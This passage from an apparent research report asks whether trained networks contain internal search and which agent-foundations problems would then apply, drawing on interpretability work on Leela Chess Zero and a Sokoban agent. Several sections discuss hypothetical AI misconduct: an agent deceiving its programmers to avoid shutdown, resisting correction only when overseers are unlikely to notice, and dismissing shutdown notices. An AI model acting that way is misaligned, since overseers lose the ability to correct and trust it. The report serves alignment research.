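The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or that it opens more than k times. An ideal agent picks whichever is more likely. When k is 20, it bets that the door will open more than 20 times, and when k is 40, it bets that the door will open at most 40 times. It switches when k is about 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

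Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not encode any of these probabilities.

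The theorem establishes that the agent's behaviour contains the information in f, in the formula argmax over a of U(f(s, a)), but not that the agent consults f when it acts. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses the model for planning. They recover the model from the agent's choices, without looking at its activations, so a table of stored answers to the same bets would also pass the test. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is sometimes used so broadly that any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains one.

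A later extension illustrates the gap between having a model and searching over it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. In the proof, an agent can perform optimally on the test goals by choosing its first action correctly and then wandering at random. It will eventually reach the door often enough, because nothing penalizes delay. It needs only the relevant probability and enough arithmetic to compare two bets. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

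The theorem is evidence that a capable agent must know something about how its environment works. This is compatible with D2, because a defender of D2 can accept that networks encode a great deal about consequences and still deny that they choose by comparing those consequences. The theorem makes O2 somewhat more likely, since training doesn't have to produce a predictive model solely for search if good performance already requires one.

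### Regression inside a forward pass

One kind of inner optimization does have direct experimental support, and researchers have called it mesa-optimization. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, studied a simple version of it. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers that followed a hidden rule, and they proposed that the network estimates the rule afresh for each sequence by reducing the error

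L(Φ) = Σ ½(next item − Φ × current item)²

where Φ is the network's current estimate of the rule and the sum runs over the items so far. In the real experiments the items are lists of numbers and Φ is a matrix. For a one-number example, take the sequence 8, 4, 2 and a starting estimate of Φ = 0. The slope of the error is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40, so one step of size 0.01 moves Φ to 0.4 and gives a prediction of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. More steps approach Φ = 0.5 and the correct prediction, 1.

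Von Oswald and colleagues first proved that a single simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can carry out one such step. They then found that a trained one-layer network did almost exactly this, judging by both its weights and its errors. The evidence was less direct for deeper and more realistic networks. Probes could read the correct next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. A seven-layer network's errors also closely matched those of seven steps of a related algorithm.

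They took the word "mesa-optimizer" from Hubinger and colleagues to emphasize that the network acquires the algorithm through training. The term fits because training minimizes one error by adjusting the weights, and the trained network minimizes another by adjusting Φ, which exists only in its activations. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), made the same connection.

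How far this extends is uncertain. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to one such step under a certain condition on the data, and that in general the trained network will not perform ordinary gradient descent on this error. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple learning tasks but very limited for anything more like real language modelling.

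Even full confirmation would lend little support to O2, because the network is choosing an estimate rather than an action. It evaluates values of Φ by how well they fit data it has already received, and nothing it does can change that data. By contrast, the agent in the shutdown model deceived its programmers because its utility depended on what they did next. The regression error does not depend on anyone's future behaviour, so minimizing it gives the network no incentive to influence whether someone turns it off.

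It is also debatable whether this is search. A person can solve the same problem directly with a standard formula, without considering any alternatives. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, noted that the post's definition of search seems to include such formulas, and said he would call them powerful heuristics instead. The regression result shows that training can build an optimization algorithm inside a network, but the problems of agent foundations also involve an objective about what happens in the world, which this algorithm lacks.

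### What this view predicts

If the argument is right, interpretability researchers should find networks that represent the results of several possible actions, score those results and act on the scores. Interfering with the scores should change the choice predictably. Such networks should be most common where tasks are varied and networks have many computation steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent Sokoban network that appears to store plans and back out of bad ones. This is at least the sort of system where search should appear on this view.

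The conditions also imply that some networks should search more than others. Researchers could train identical networks, one on ten mazes and one on ten million, then look for search in both. The toy model implies that the second network should rely more on search. Removing a network's memory, or building an external search around the network during training, should reduce its internal search. Wentworth's argument also implies that one procedure should serve many subgoals, and that replacing the procedure's target should redirect the network without making it incompetent.

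The strongest evidence against the view that training produces optimizers would be a complete explanation, using only heuristics, of how a network performs well on highly varied and unfamiliar problems. The explanation would have to predict the network's choices in new cases, including its mistakes. Evidence that increasing the variety of tasks keeps producing more heuristics and never a search would also count against the view.

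Merely failing to find search is much weaker evidence. *Searching for Search* warns that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond familiar examples, so researchers could examine an unfamiliar search algorithm without recognizing it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could also say that the relevant systems did not exist yet. That explanation is becoming less convincing because developers now train far larger networks on far more varied tasks, the conditions under which search should appear if the argument is right.

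## What a network must be like for the problems to apply

The dissolution argument and the optimizer reply differ on whether trained networks search, but both rest on the assumption that the answer would settle the dispute. A third view is that it would not, first because several of the problems concern any system that reasons about a world containing itself, however the system computes, and second because a system can steer the world towards a goal without searching.

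### Agents inside the world they reason about

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problems of agent foundations with two invented characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is smart enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and a complete model would have to contain a complete model of Emmy. Her world may also contain copies of her, or others who can predict what she will do.

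The usual formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so its list of possible environments leaves out any environment that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if two AIXI agents share a world, each faces an environment missing from its list, so guarantees that assume the true environment is on the list no longer apply.

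Emmy's difficulties do not depend on search, since a network made entirely of heuristics is also smaller than the world it runs in, and other systems can also copy or predict it. The argument is right about that. But a system can be part of the world without being in Emmy's position. Leela runs on a computer in the physical world, yet it models only a chessboard, which does not include Leela. For these problems, it is more like Alexei. The argument therefore changes the question from whether a network searches to whether its model of the world includes itself, and researchers would still have to look inside the network to answer that.

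### Steering without searching

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski objects to the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The definition covers only systems that search internally. Evan Hubinger later called it "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, and named the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative. Dennett holds that a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict its behavior.

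Demski divides optimization into selection and control. A *selection* process, such as training a network, tries out candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one. A *control* process gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course, possibly with a simple model of where the target is and a formula for intercepting it. Researchers can recognize selection by what happens inside a system, but they recognize control by how effectively the system brings something about.

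A thermostat is a simple controller, and a plant is a far more complex one that achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent representation of a target. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it runs a selection process internally. Demski agrees that such a program is clearly like an agent, but thinks that "things become 'agent-like' somewhere before this stage". Search isn't sufficient for steering either, because, as one commenter on the post pointed out, a system that searches for plans using a badly mistaken model of the world may fail to optimize anything outside itself.

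*Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical controller for a lunar lander, trained in a simulation where the landing pad is always red. It might learn three rules. If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, do the reverse. If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%. This controller doesn't compare outcomes, but if the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it will steer the lander competently into the crater.

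Hubinger replied in the comments that simple examples like this are possible, but that he expected a system to need optimization for its abilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. The post suggests that an agent that follows such rules could become highly capable by calling complex subroutines, but some of those subroutines would themselves search. The example therefore shows that a system can pursue the wrong target without search, but not whether such a system could be competent enough to be dangerous.

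In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski argues that the internal algorithm doesn't matter if the consequences are the same, so an equally effective controller is equally concerning. He also doubts that anyone can say where search stops. Shortcuts that narrow the search, methods like calculus that find the best option directly, and decision trees that do only a little computation all fall between trying every option and looking answers up in a table. Richard Ngo objected that Demski's broad category would include every highly competent system. Demski then restricted it to systems that are not wholly short-sighted, though he was not sure how to define that.

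The phrase "equally effective" is the weak point here. The lander's rules are as effective as a search for red ground only in conditions like those in training. If a thruster failed, a system that searched over predicted flights could find another way to reach the red patch, but the rules would fail. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps to predict where a system will remain competent in new conditions, even if the mechanism is not what causes the harm. We cannot learn this from behaviour during training because, as the AI safety organization Redwood Research points out, AIs with quite different motives could all behave in the way that training favours.

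Demski also gives a reason to care whether a system represents an objective explicitly. Such a system could pursue the same wrong goal in many situations, using whatever means are available, whereas if a system has only learned a bad habit, there is little reason to expect its next one to push in the same direction. He is not convinced that this is enough to set aside the broader category, but thinks a definition that requires an explicit objective might turn out to be more useful.

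### Five properties to look for

These arguments suggest breaking the question of whether a network "is an optimizer" into five properties that researchers can test separately:

1. The network represents future actions or outcomes.
2. Those representations cause its output.
3. It compares alternatives.
4. It evaluates them by a separable objective, meaning an internal criterion for good outcomes that can change while the machinery that finds actions stays the same.
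5. Its planning is general, and its model can include itself, its overseers or its successors.

A probe can provide evidence for property 1, but showing property 2 requires an intervention such as patching or ablation. Look-ahead needs only these two properties. Search also needs property 3 and some way of scoring the candidates. The scoring need not be separable, since a chess network might score positions by features that are useful only for winning.

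A network can have a later property without having all the earlier ones. For example, it could have a separable objective but compute the best action directly, as one can with calculus, and never compare alternatives. Property 5 also combines two things that can occur separately. A route planner could cover every road on Earth and have no representation of itself, while a narrow system for cooling a data centre might model the computer it runs on. A language model can also write a description of its own shutdown without that description influencing what it does next. The properties may belong to a whole system rather than to a single forward pass, as when a model compares plans in its written reasoning.

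### Which problems need which properties

Agent-foundations research did not use this list of properties, so the analysis below is this report's own interpretation of which properties each problem requires, based on how the problem works. It separates problems that arise in the network's own reasoning from related trouble that can arise without such reasoning.

**Self-reference and logical uncertainty.** Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. A chess player knows the rules but doesn't know whether White can force a win. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory, and that simply updating on each newly proved fact can make an agent's beliefs swing wildly. Any system with limited computing power will miss some consequences of what it knows, so a network can have logical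 uncertainty without any of the five properties. The wild swings are a defect of one way of reasoning, which a network might not use.

The problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills requires much more. The network has to use a model that includes itself to predict the result of each choice, then compare the results and act on the comparison. This requires properties 1 to 3 and the self-modelling part of property 5. The objective need not be separable, because any criterion that ranks ten dollars above five is enough. A network that has learned to take the larger bill without predicting and comparing results avoids the problem.

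Many networks choose their outputs partly at random, so they rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. This prevents the division by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it does not ensure sensible predictions. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will then predict that going right leads to disaster, because it goes right only when it is broken. If it avoids the right path because of that prediction, its reasoning is faulty.

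**Decisions with predictors.** In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 when it is high and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always answers 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. The obvious reasoning, that she should show a low card because she loses nothing by it, therefore leads her to the worse policy.

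A network that shows low cards by rote loses the same 50 cents. Training could produce such a network if it scores each action separately, because showing a low card always scores better than hiding it. Only training that compares whole policies, with Bob adjusting to each, would favour hiding. So a predictable network with none of the five properties can do badly against a predictor. The network itself faces the puzzle of how to choose only if it has properties 1 to 3 and a model that includes the predictor's view of it.

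**Trust in successors.** A driver planning a route through a new city trusts a later self to handle each turn of the wheel. Demski and Garrabrant use a similar example to show that any long-term plan involves some such trust. This trust is hard to justify in theory. An agent cannot simply trust its own style of reasoning, but if it trusts its future self without a reason, it may put a task off forever because it can always do it later.

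This problem seems to require all five properties. The network must compare building a successor with not building one, and its model must include that successor. It probably also needs an objective separable from its methods, because it must judge whether the successor's different and better methods will serve the same objective. If a network's criterion for success is inseparable from its own methods, it has no clear way to judge this. The corresponding problem for people, whether they can trust a system more capable than they are, requires none of the properties.

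**Resistance to correction.** The agent in the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues interferes with its shutdown button because it compares predicted outcomes. To do this, it needs properties 1 to 3, a model that includes the programmers, and a criterion that scores outcomes in the world. An agent can resist once without a separable criterion. But if it resists consistently across situations and finds new methods when old ones fail, its behavior is much easier to explain with a separable criterion. Separability might also help the programmers, since it would give them a specific thing to find and change.

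Without these properties, a network could still learn a habit that interferes with correction. An office assistant trained to finish tasks might learn to dismiss any message that interrupts one, including a notice that it is about to be shut down. The habit could be a real nuisance, but it would not lead the assistant to copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down.

**Over-optimization of a flawed objective.** This problem is known as Goodhart's law. A measure that normally tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for it. Demski and Garrabrant give a statistical version. For example, suppose the true values of 100 candidate plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each plan's score is its true value plus or minus 10, with equal odds. The highest-scoring plan will have a score of about 12.2 but a true value of only about 2.2, because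 10 points of that score are error.

The danger depends on how selective the system is. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, a proposal in which a system chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a set of options people already trust. If the scores of those options are wrong by at most c on average, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.1, this limit is 0.2 when the system chooses from the top half and 10 when it chooses from the top 1%.

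To over-optimize in its own choices, a network needs only properties 1 to 3 and some way of scoring candidates, not a separable objective or a model of itself. Training can also over-optimize a flawed measure, even when the resulting network has none of the properties, because training is itself a selection process.

| Problem | Needed for the problem to arise in the network's own reasoning | Trouble possible without the five properties |
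|---|---|---|
| Self-reference and logical uncertainty | 1–3, and a model that includes itself | Ignorance of what its knowledge implies |
| Decisions with predictors | 1–3, and a model that includes the predictor | Losses to anyone who can predict it |
| Trust in successors | All five | People's difficulty in trusting the network |
| Resistance to correction | 1–3, and a model that includes its overseers; 4 for systematic resistance | Habits that happen to obstruct correction |
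| Over-optimization | 1–3, and some way of scoring candidates | Training that exploits a flawed measure |

On this analysis, evidence that a network searches when playing a board game is directly relevant to the problem of over-optimization, but much less relevant to the problems of correction and successors, because the game involves neither.

### Whether the problems cause trouble in practice

A defender of the dissolution argument can accept all this and still ask what harm the problems do. If a problem applies to any system that reasons about a world containing itself, it applies to people too, and people take the ten-dollar bill without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant make this point themselves, adding that mathematicians seem to cope well enough with unproved statements and that evolution built human brains without understanding any of the theory. So the fact that a problem applies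 regardless of mechanism is no reason to expect a network to fail. Anyone who thinks the problem matters has to show that it causes trouble in real systems.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that the problems show something is wrong with the basic concepts people use to think about agency. They think developers who rely on those concepts to build powerful optimizers would be in a bad position, and they doubt that ordinary work on making systems more capable will clear up the confusion. They write that they are not imagining real systems causing problems by being "bad at counterfactuals", and that in most cases they don't directly connect a research problem to a specific failure.

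This is a reasonable case for doing the research, but it does not answer the defender's question, because trained networks could behave well even if the concepts are badly confused.

Evolution suggests a better answer for some of the problems. It produced capable agents without a theory, but those agents do not share its "objective" of reproductive success. Demski and Garrabrant note that people want many other things, and that some people understand evolution and even manipulate it. Training by trial and error should be good at removing faults that lower the score it measures. An agent that kept taking the five-dollar bill would score badly, and training would correct it. But training does not protect against faults in what the score measures, or in what the agent is aiming for, when the agent scores well.

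The demand for evidence is therefore hardest to meet for self-reference, because training should remove the most obvious failures. It is easiest to meet for over-optimization, because Charles Goodhart's original observation, made in 1975, was about monetary policy and involved no ideal agent. Resistance to correction falls in between. Training could penalize it whenever overseers notice it, but a network that modelled its overseers might resist only when they were unlikely to notice.

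## Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have looked inside Leela Chess Zero for the first three of the five properties: whether it represents future moves, whether those representations affect its output, and whether it compares alternatives. Chess suits this work because the rules define exactly what a future move is, and a strong engine can calculate which line of play is best.

### The network without its search

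The complete Leela engine runs a tree search guided by a network. The network has a policy output, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy output alone, without the search that programmers had added. The network is strong even without it. A bot that plays directly from the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs but below those of the best human players.

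The network is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. It keeps separate activations for each square, and the attention heads pass information between squares. It finally scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, at the squares those moves involve, so they looked there.

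They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move in the starting position. They kept only those in which Leela gave each of the winning player's moves at least 50% probability and a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave each at most 10%. This left 22,500 puzzles. Because they chose positions likely to need look-ahead, the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

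### The knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In the example puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. The altered copy differs at h6, which is on the file the rook attacks along. Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time.

In the early layers, patching does the most damage at h6, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, an empty square that the rook will not reach until two moves later. In the late layers, it is g6, where the knight lands and where the network reads off the score of its immediate move.

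The same pattern holds on average over all 22,500 puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 causes the average log-odds loss of 1.88 mentioned earlier. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues also patched the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. The most damaging of these 61 squares in each puzzle caused an average loss of 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

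If the network uses information stored at h4 to choose a knight move to g6, that information must move from h4 to g6. An attention head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and the weight controls how much one square receives from the other. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), mattered far more than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

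Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, stopping the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 should hide what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers tested this on puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move, blocking only the heads for the piece that makes the third move. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

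They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square, given the square t where the first move lands. It scores each square y by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. An attention head computes its weights in nearly the same way, so the probe looks for the information in a form that a head could use. It found the right square in 92% of puzzles that it had not seen in training. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights managed 15%.

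These results are hard to explain with heuristics that refer only to features of the present board, but easier to explain with more elaborate ones. Leela might have learned to mark any square from which a rook could trap a boxed-in king, and to favour sacrifices that open a line to a marked square. Patching at h4 would then disrupt its choice of move, and a probe for the future move would succeed. Such a rule is arguably a form of look-ahead, since the mark represents a future move and affects the present one, but it doesn't work out what happens after each move in turn.

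Jenner and colleagues cannot settle which of these Leela does because they lack a precise description of the algorithm. They also found the effects were much stronger when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The two moves share a square in 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, removing the single weight in L12H12 did less damage than removing all its other weights. A general procedure for playing out moves should not depend so heavily on whether two moves end on the same square.

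### Seven moves ahead and two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and confirmed that the effects of patching depend heavily on this pattern. When the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, patching L12H12 reduces the log-odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

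Cruz also tested the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the third move's square, and hardly any when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. The third move shows the same dependence on the moves before it. L12H12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

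A mechanism that works on moves 1 to 3 and again on moves 3 to 5 looks more like a reusable procedure than a store of separate responses. However, the procedure could be recognizing the same pattern at different points in a line of play, and Cruz acknowledges being unable to tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Each first move also had to be followed by a reply and a third move that were likely according to the network. Only 609 puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the odds that Leela would begin the other line. The effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments, and Cruz shows them only as curves, for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

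This means that information about a later move in one line affects whether Leela chooses the other. That can happen without any part of the network comparing the two lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so reducing B's weight relative to the other moves raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have 48% and all other moves share 4%. If patching halves B's weight relative to the others, A rises to 48/76, or about 63%, although A's own weight has not changed.

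L12H12 also seemed to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between the two lines. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with a large set of simpler components, traced which ones affected each candidate move, and found that the pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. They think this fits the way the network scores each move from the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

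Scoring candidates in parallel can still be search if the score of each first move reflects what would follow from it. It is not known whether Leela's scores depend on how good the outcome of each line is or on how closely the line resembles ones that won in training. Cruz's experiment is suggestive evidence of search, but it used a few hundred unusual positions.

### Winning moves that the network finds and drops

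Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) looked at ones it gets wrong. To find which move the network would play if it stopped at a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy output. In a tournament between these truncated versions, playing strength rose with depth, from a rating of 351 for the raw input to about 1,000 for the middle layers, 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network.

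In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the complete network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They kept only puzzles in which the network finds the rest of the winning line once the correct earlier moves have been played.

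The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. However, when Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after the correct move and after the move it had played, its value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found that the network still looked ahead. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

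Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the solutions that the network drops depend on look-ahead. They took forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they removed the one weight in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In those cases, the intermediate solution depended on this route from the future move to the present one. In the rest, other routes or plain heuristics were enough to keep the correct move first.

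To find out what overrides the solution, they measured which kinds of move each layer favours. Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, has hand-written scores for concepts such as king safety. For a concept c, they calculated

Δc = sum over m of π(m) × (c(s_m) − c(s))

where π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, s is the present position and s_m is the position after the move. For example, if a layer gives 80% to a move that raises king safety by 0.5 and 20% to one that lowers it by 1, then Δc = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call this learned caution a safety prior, where "safety" just means cautious chess.

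They then steered the network to play less cautiously. The best setting lowered the weight the second-to-last layer gave to reducing the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles not used to choose that setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

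This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but weaker evidence that steering simply releases a solution the network has already worked out. The vector added at every square was half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large change. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices and attacks, so a more aggressive network will find some of them whether or not it has calculated them. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their concepts were merely stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect.

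Lin and colleagues examined one position that supports the same conclusion. White can give checkmate immediately, but the newer Leela network assigns the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the error to components that give too much weight to a defensive duty of one of White's pawns.

Leela makes a mistake on the forgotten puzzles by the standard of its own training. Its developers train the policy to match the results of a tree search, and the target probability for each move is the share of the search's visits that went to it. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on every forgotten puzzle, and the target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The second-to-last layer was closer to the target than the final output in 77.5% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, and a caution that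 helps in most games carries over to them.

### What an overruled plan means for the optimizer reply

Premise O3 is that a network which searches resembles the ideal agent closely enough for the agent's problems to arise in it. The ideal agent always takes the action it rates highest, so in the shutdown example a difference between 8.3 and 6 is enough to make it deceive its programmers. But Leela can represent a winning line, rank its first move highest at an intermediate layer, and then play a different move. So even if researchers found a complete search inside a network, they could not infer that the network would act on the result without knowing what else influences the output and how strongly.

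This favours the moderate form of the dissolution argument, in which search is a local tool among many heuristics, but it is little reason for comfort. The last layer spoils some solutions but makes the network much stronger overall. Of the 23,601 puzzles the network solves, the correct move would rank first in only 76.7% if the output were read from the second-to-last layer.

The override may also be fragile. If forgotten positions had come up in training, the targets would have pushed the network towards the winning move, so broader training might reduce the override, though nobody has tested this. Adding search outside the network does reduce it. When Sandmann and colleagues let the complete engine examine up to 8 positions, it played the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 92.0% for up to 128 positions and 99.1% for up to 2,048. A plan that the network drops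 in a single forward pass can therefore still guide the whole engine, which uses the network many times, so judging Leela only by its immediate choices would underestimate what the engine can do.

Which plans a habit overrules also depends on what training rewarded. Leela's caution works against sacrifices because caution usually wins games. In a system whose plans could harm people, a habit might suppress a harmful plan or a helpful one. The chess result shows that habits can overrule plans, but gives no reason to expect them to overrule the plans people would want stopped.

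### Training on the results of a search

A defender of the dissolution argument can object that Leela is a special case. According to Jenner and colleagues, its developers trained this network to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier Leela network had guided. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the positions examined so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total for all moves, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search visits a move often if it keeps leading to good positions. On the forgotten puzzles, the training search made a median of 861 visits before it stopped. Each training target therefore summarizes an explicit comparison of hundreds of outcomes.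 It is not very surprising that a network trained on a direct optimizer's answers learns to anticipate moves, and this is weak evidence about networks trained in other ways.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat Leela as typical, but it doesn't explain away the finding. The targets contain only the share of visits for each immediate move, not the lines of play that the search examined. They didn't include the rook's later move to h4, so the network had to develop its own way of representing it. In Millidge's terms, Leela is an amortised optimizer that came to look ahead in order to imitate a direct one. He doubted that a powerful optimizer would form within one forward pass. What researchers have found in Leela is much less than that, but it is a step in that direction.

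Language models also learn to imitate the results of planning, because people plan much of what they write, though this text is far less consistent than Leela's targets. Sandmann and colleagues point out a closer parallel in models trained to reason before answering. During this training, the model writes several chains of reasoning for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful chains more likely. Like Leela's training, this uses the results of a search to train the network that guides the search. However, Leela's search can correct the network's bias against a move by finding that the move leads to a good position, whereas a language model that almost never writes the right chain of reasoning will almost never receive a reward for it.

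Hubinger and colleagues expected an external search to reduce the need for an internal one, which would make look-ahead in Leela more surprising. But this consideration is weak here, because the network is trained to predict the search's result on its own. Evidence from a network trained without any search would answer the objection better, and researchers have reported such evidence for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

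### Which of the five properties Leela has

Leela represents future moves (property 1), and those representations affect its choice (property 2), at least in difficult tactical positions. The causal experiments are the main evidence for this. The forgotten puzzles show that the representations can affect its choice without determining it.

The evidence that Leela compares alternatives (property 3) is weaker. Leela has information about two lines at once, and both influence the probabilities, but no one has shown that it scores the lines by how well they turn out.

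No one has shown a separable objective (property 4) either. The value output is a candidate because it scores positions and is separate from the policy output, but the policy does not simply choose the move that leads to the highest value. It goes against the value output's ranking in nearly all forgotten puzzles. Steering changed how much the network favoured caution while leaving most of its skill intact. This is only a small step towards changing an aim without changing the means, because caution is a preference for certain kinds of move within the same game. A more direct test would be to change something inside the network so that it plays to lose, and see whether it uses its look-ahead to lose quickly.

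Property 5 is absent. Leela's input describes a chessboard and the game's recent history, and nothing in it refers to the network, its developers or the network that will replace it.

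## Plan construction in a Sokoban agent

Leela's look-ahead is weak evidence about networks in general because its developers trained it on the results of tree searches. By contrast, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned from rewards alone, with no search program at any stage, yet researchers have found plans inside it and worked out much of how it constructs them.

### A puzzle agent with no built-in search

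In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and at most 8 by 8 squares to move in. Pushing each box to the nearest target as soon as possible often blocks the way for another box, so planning ahead helps.

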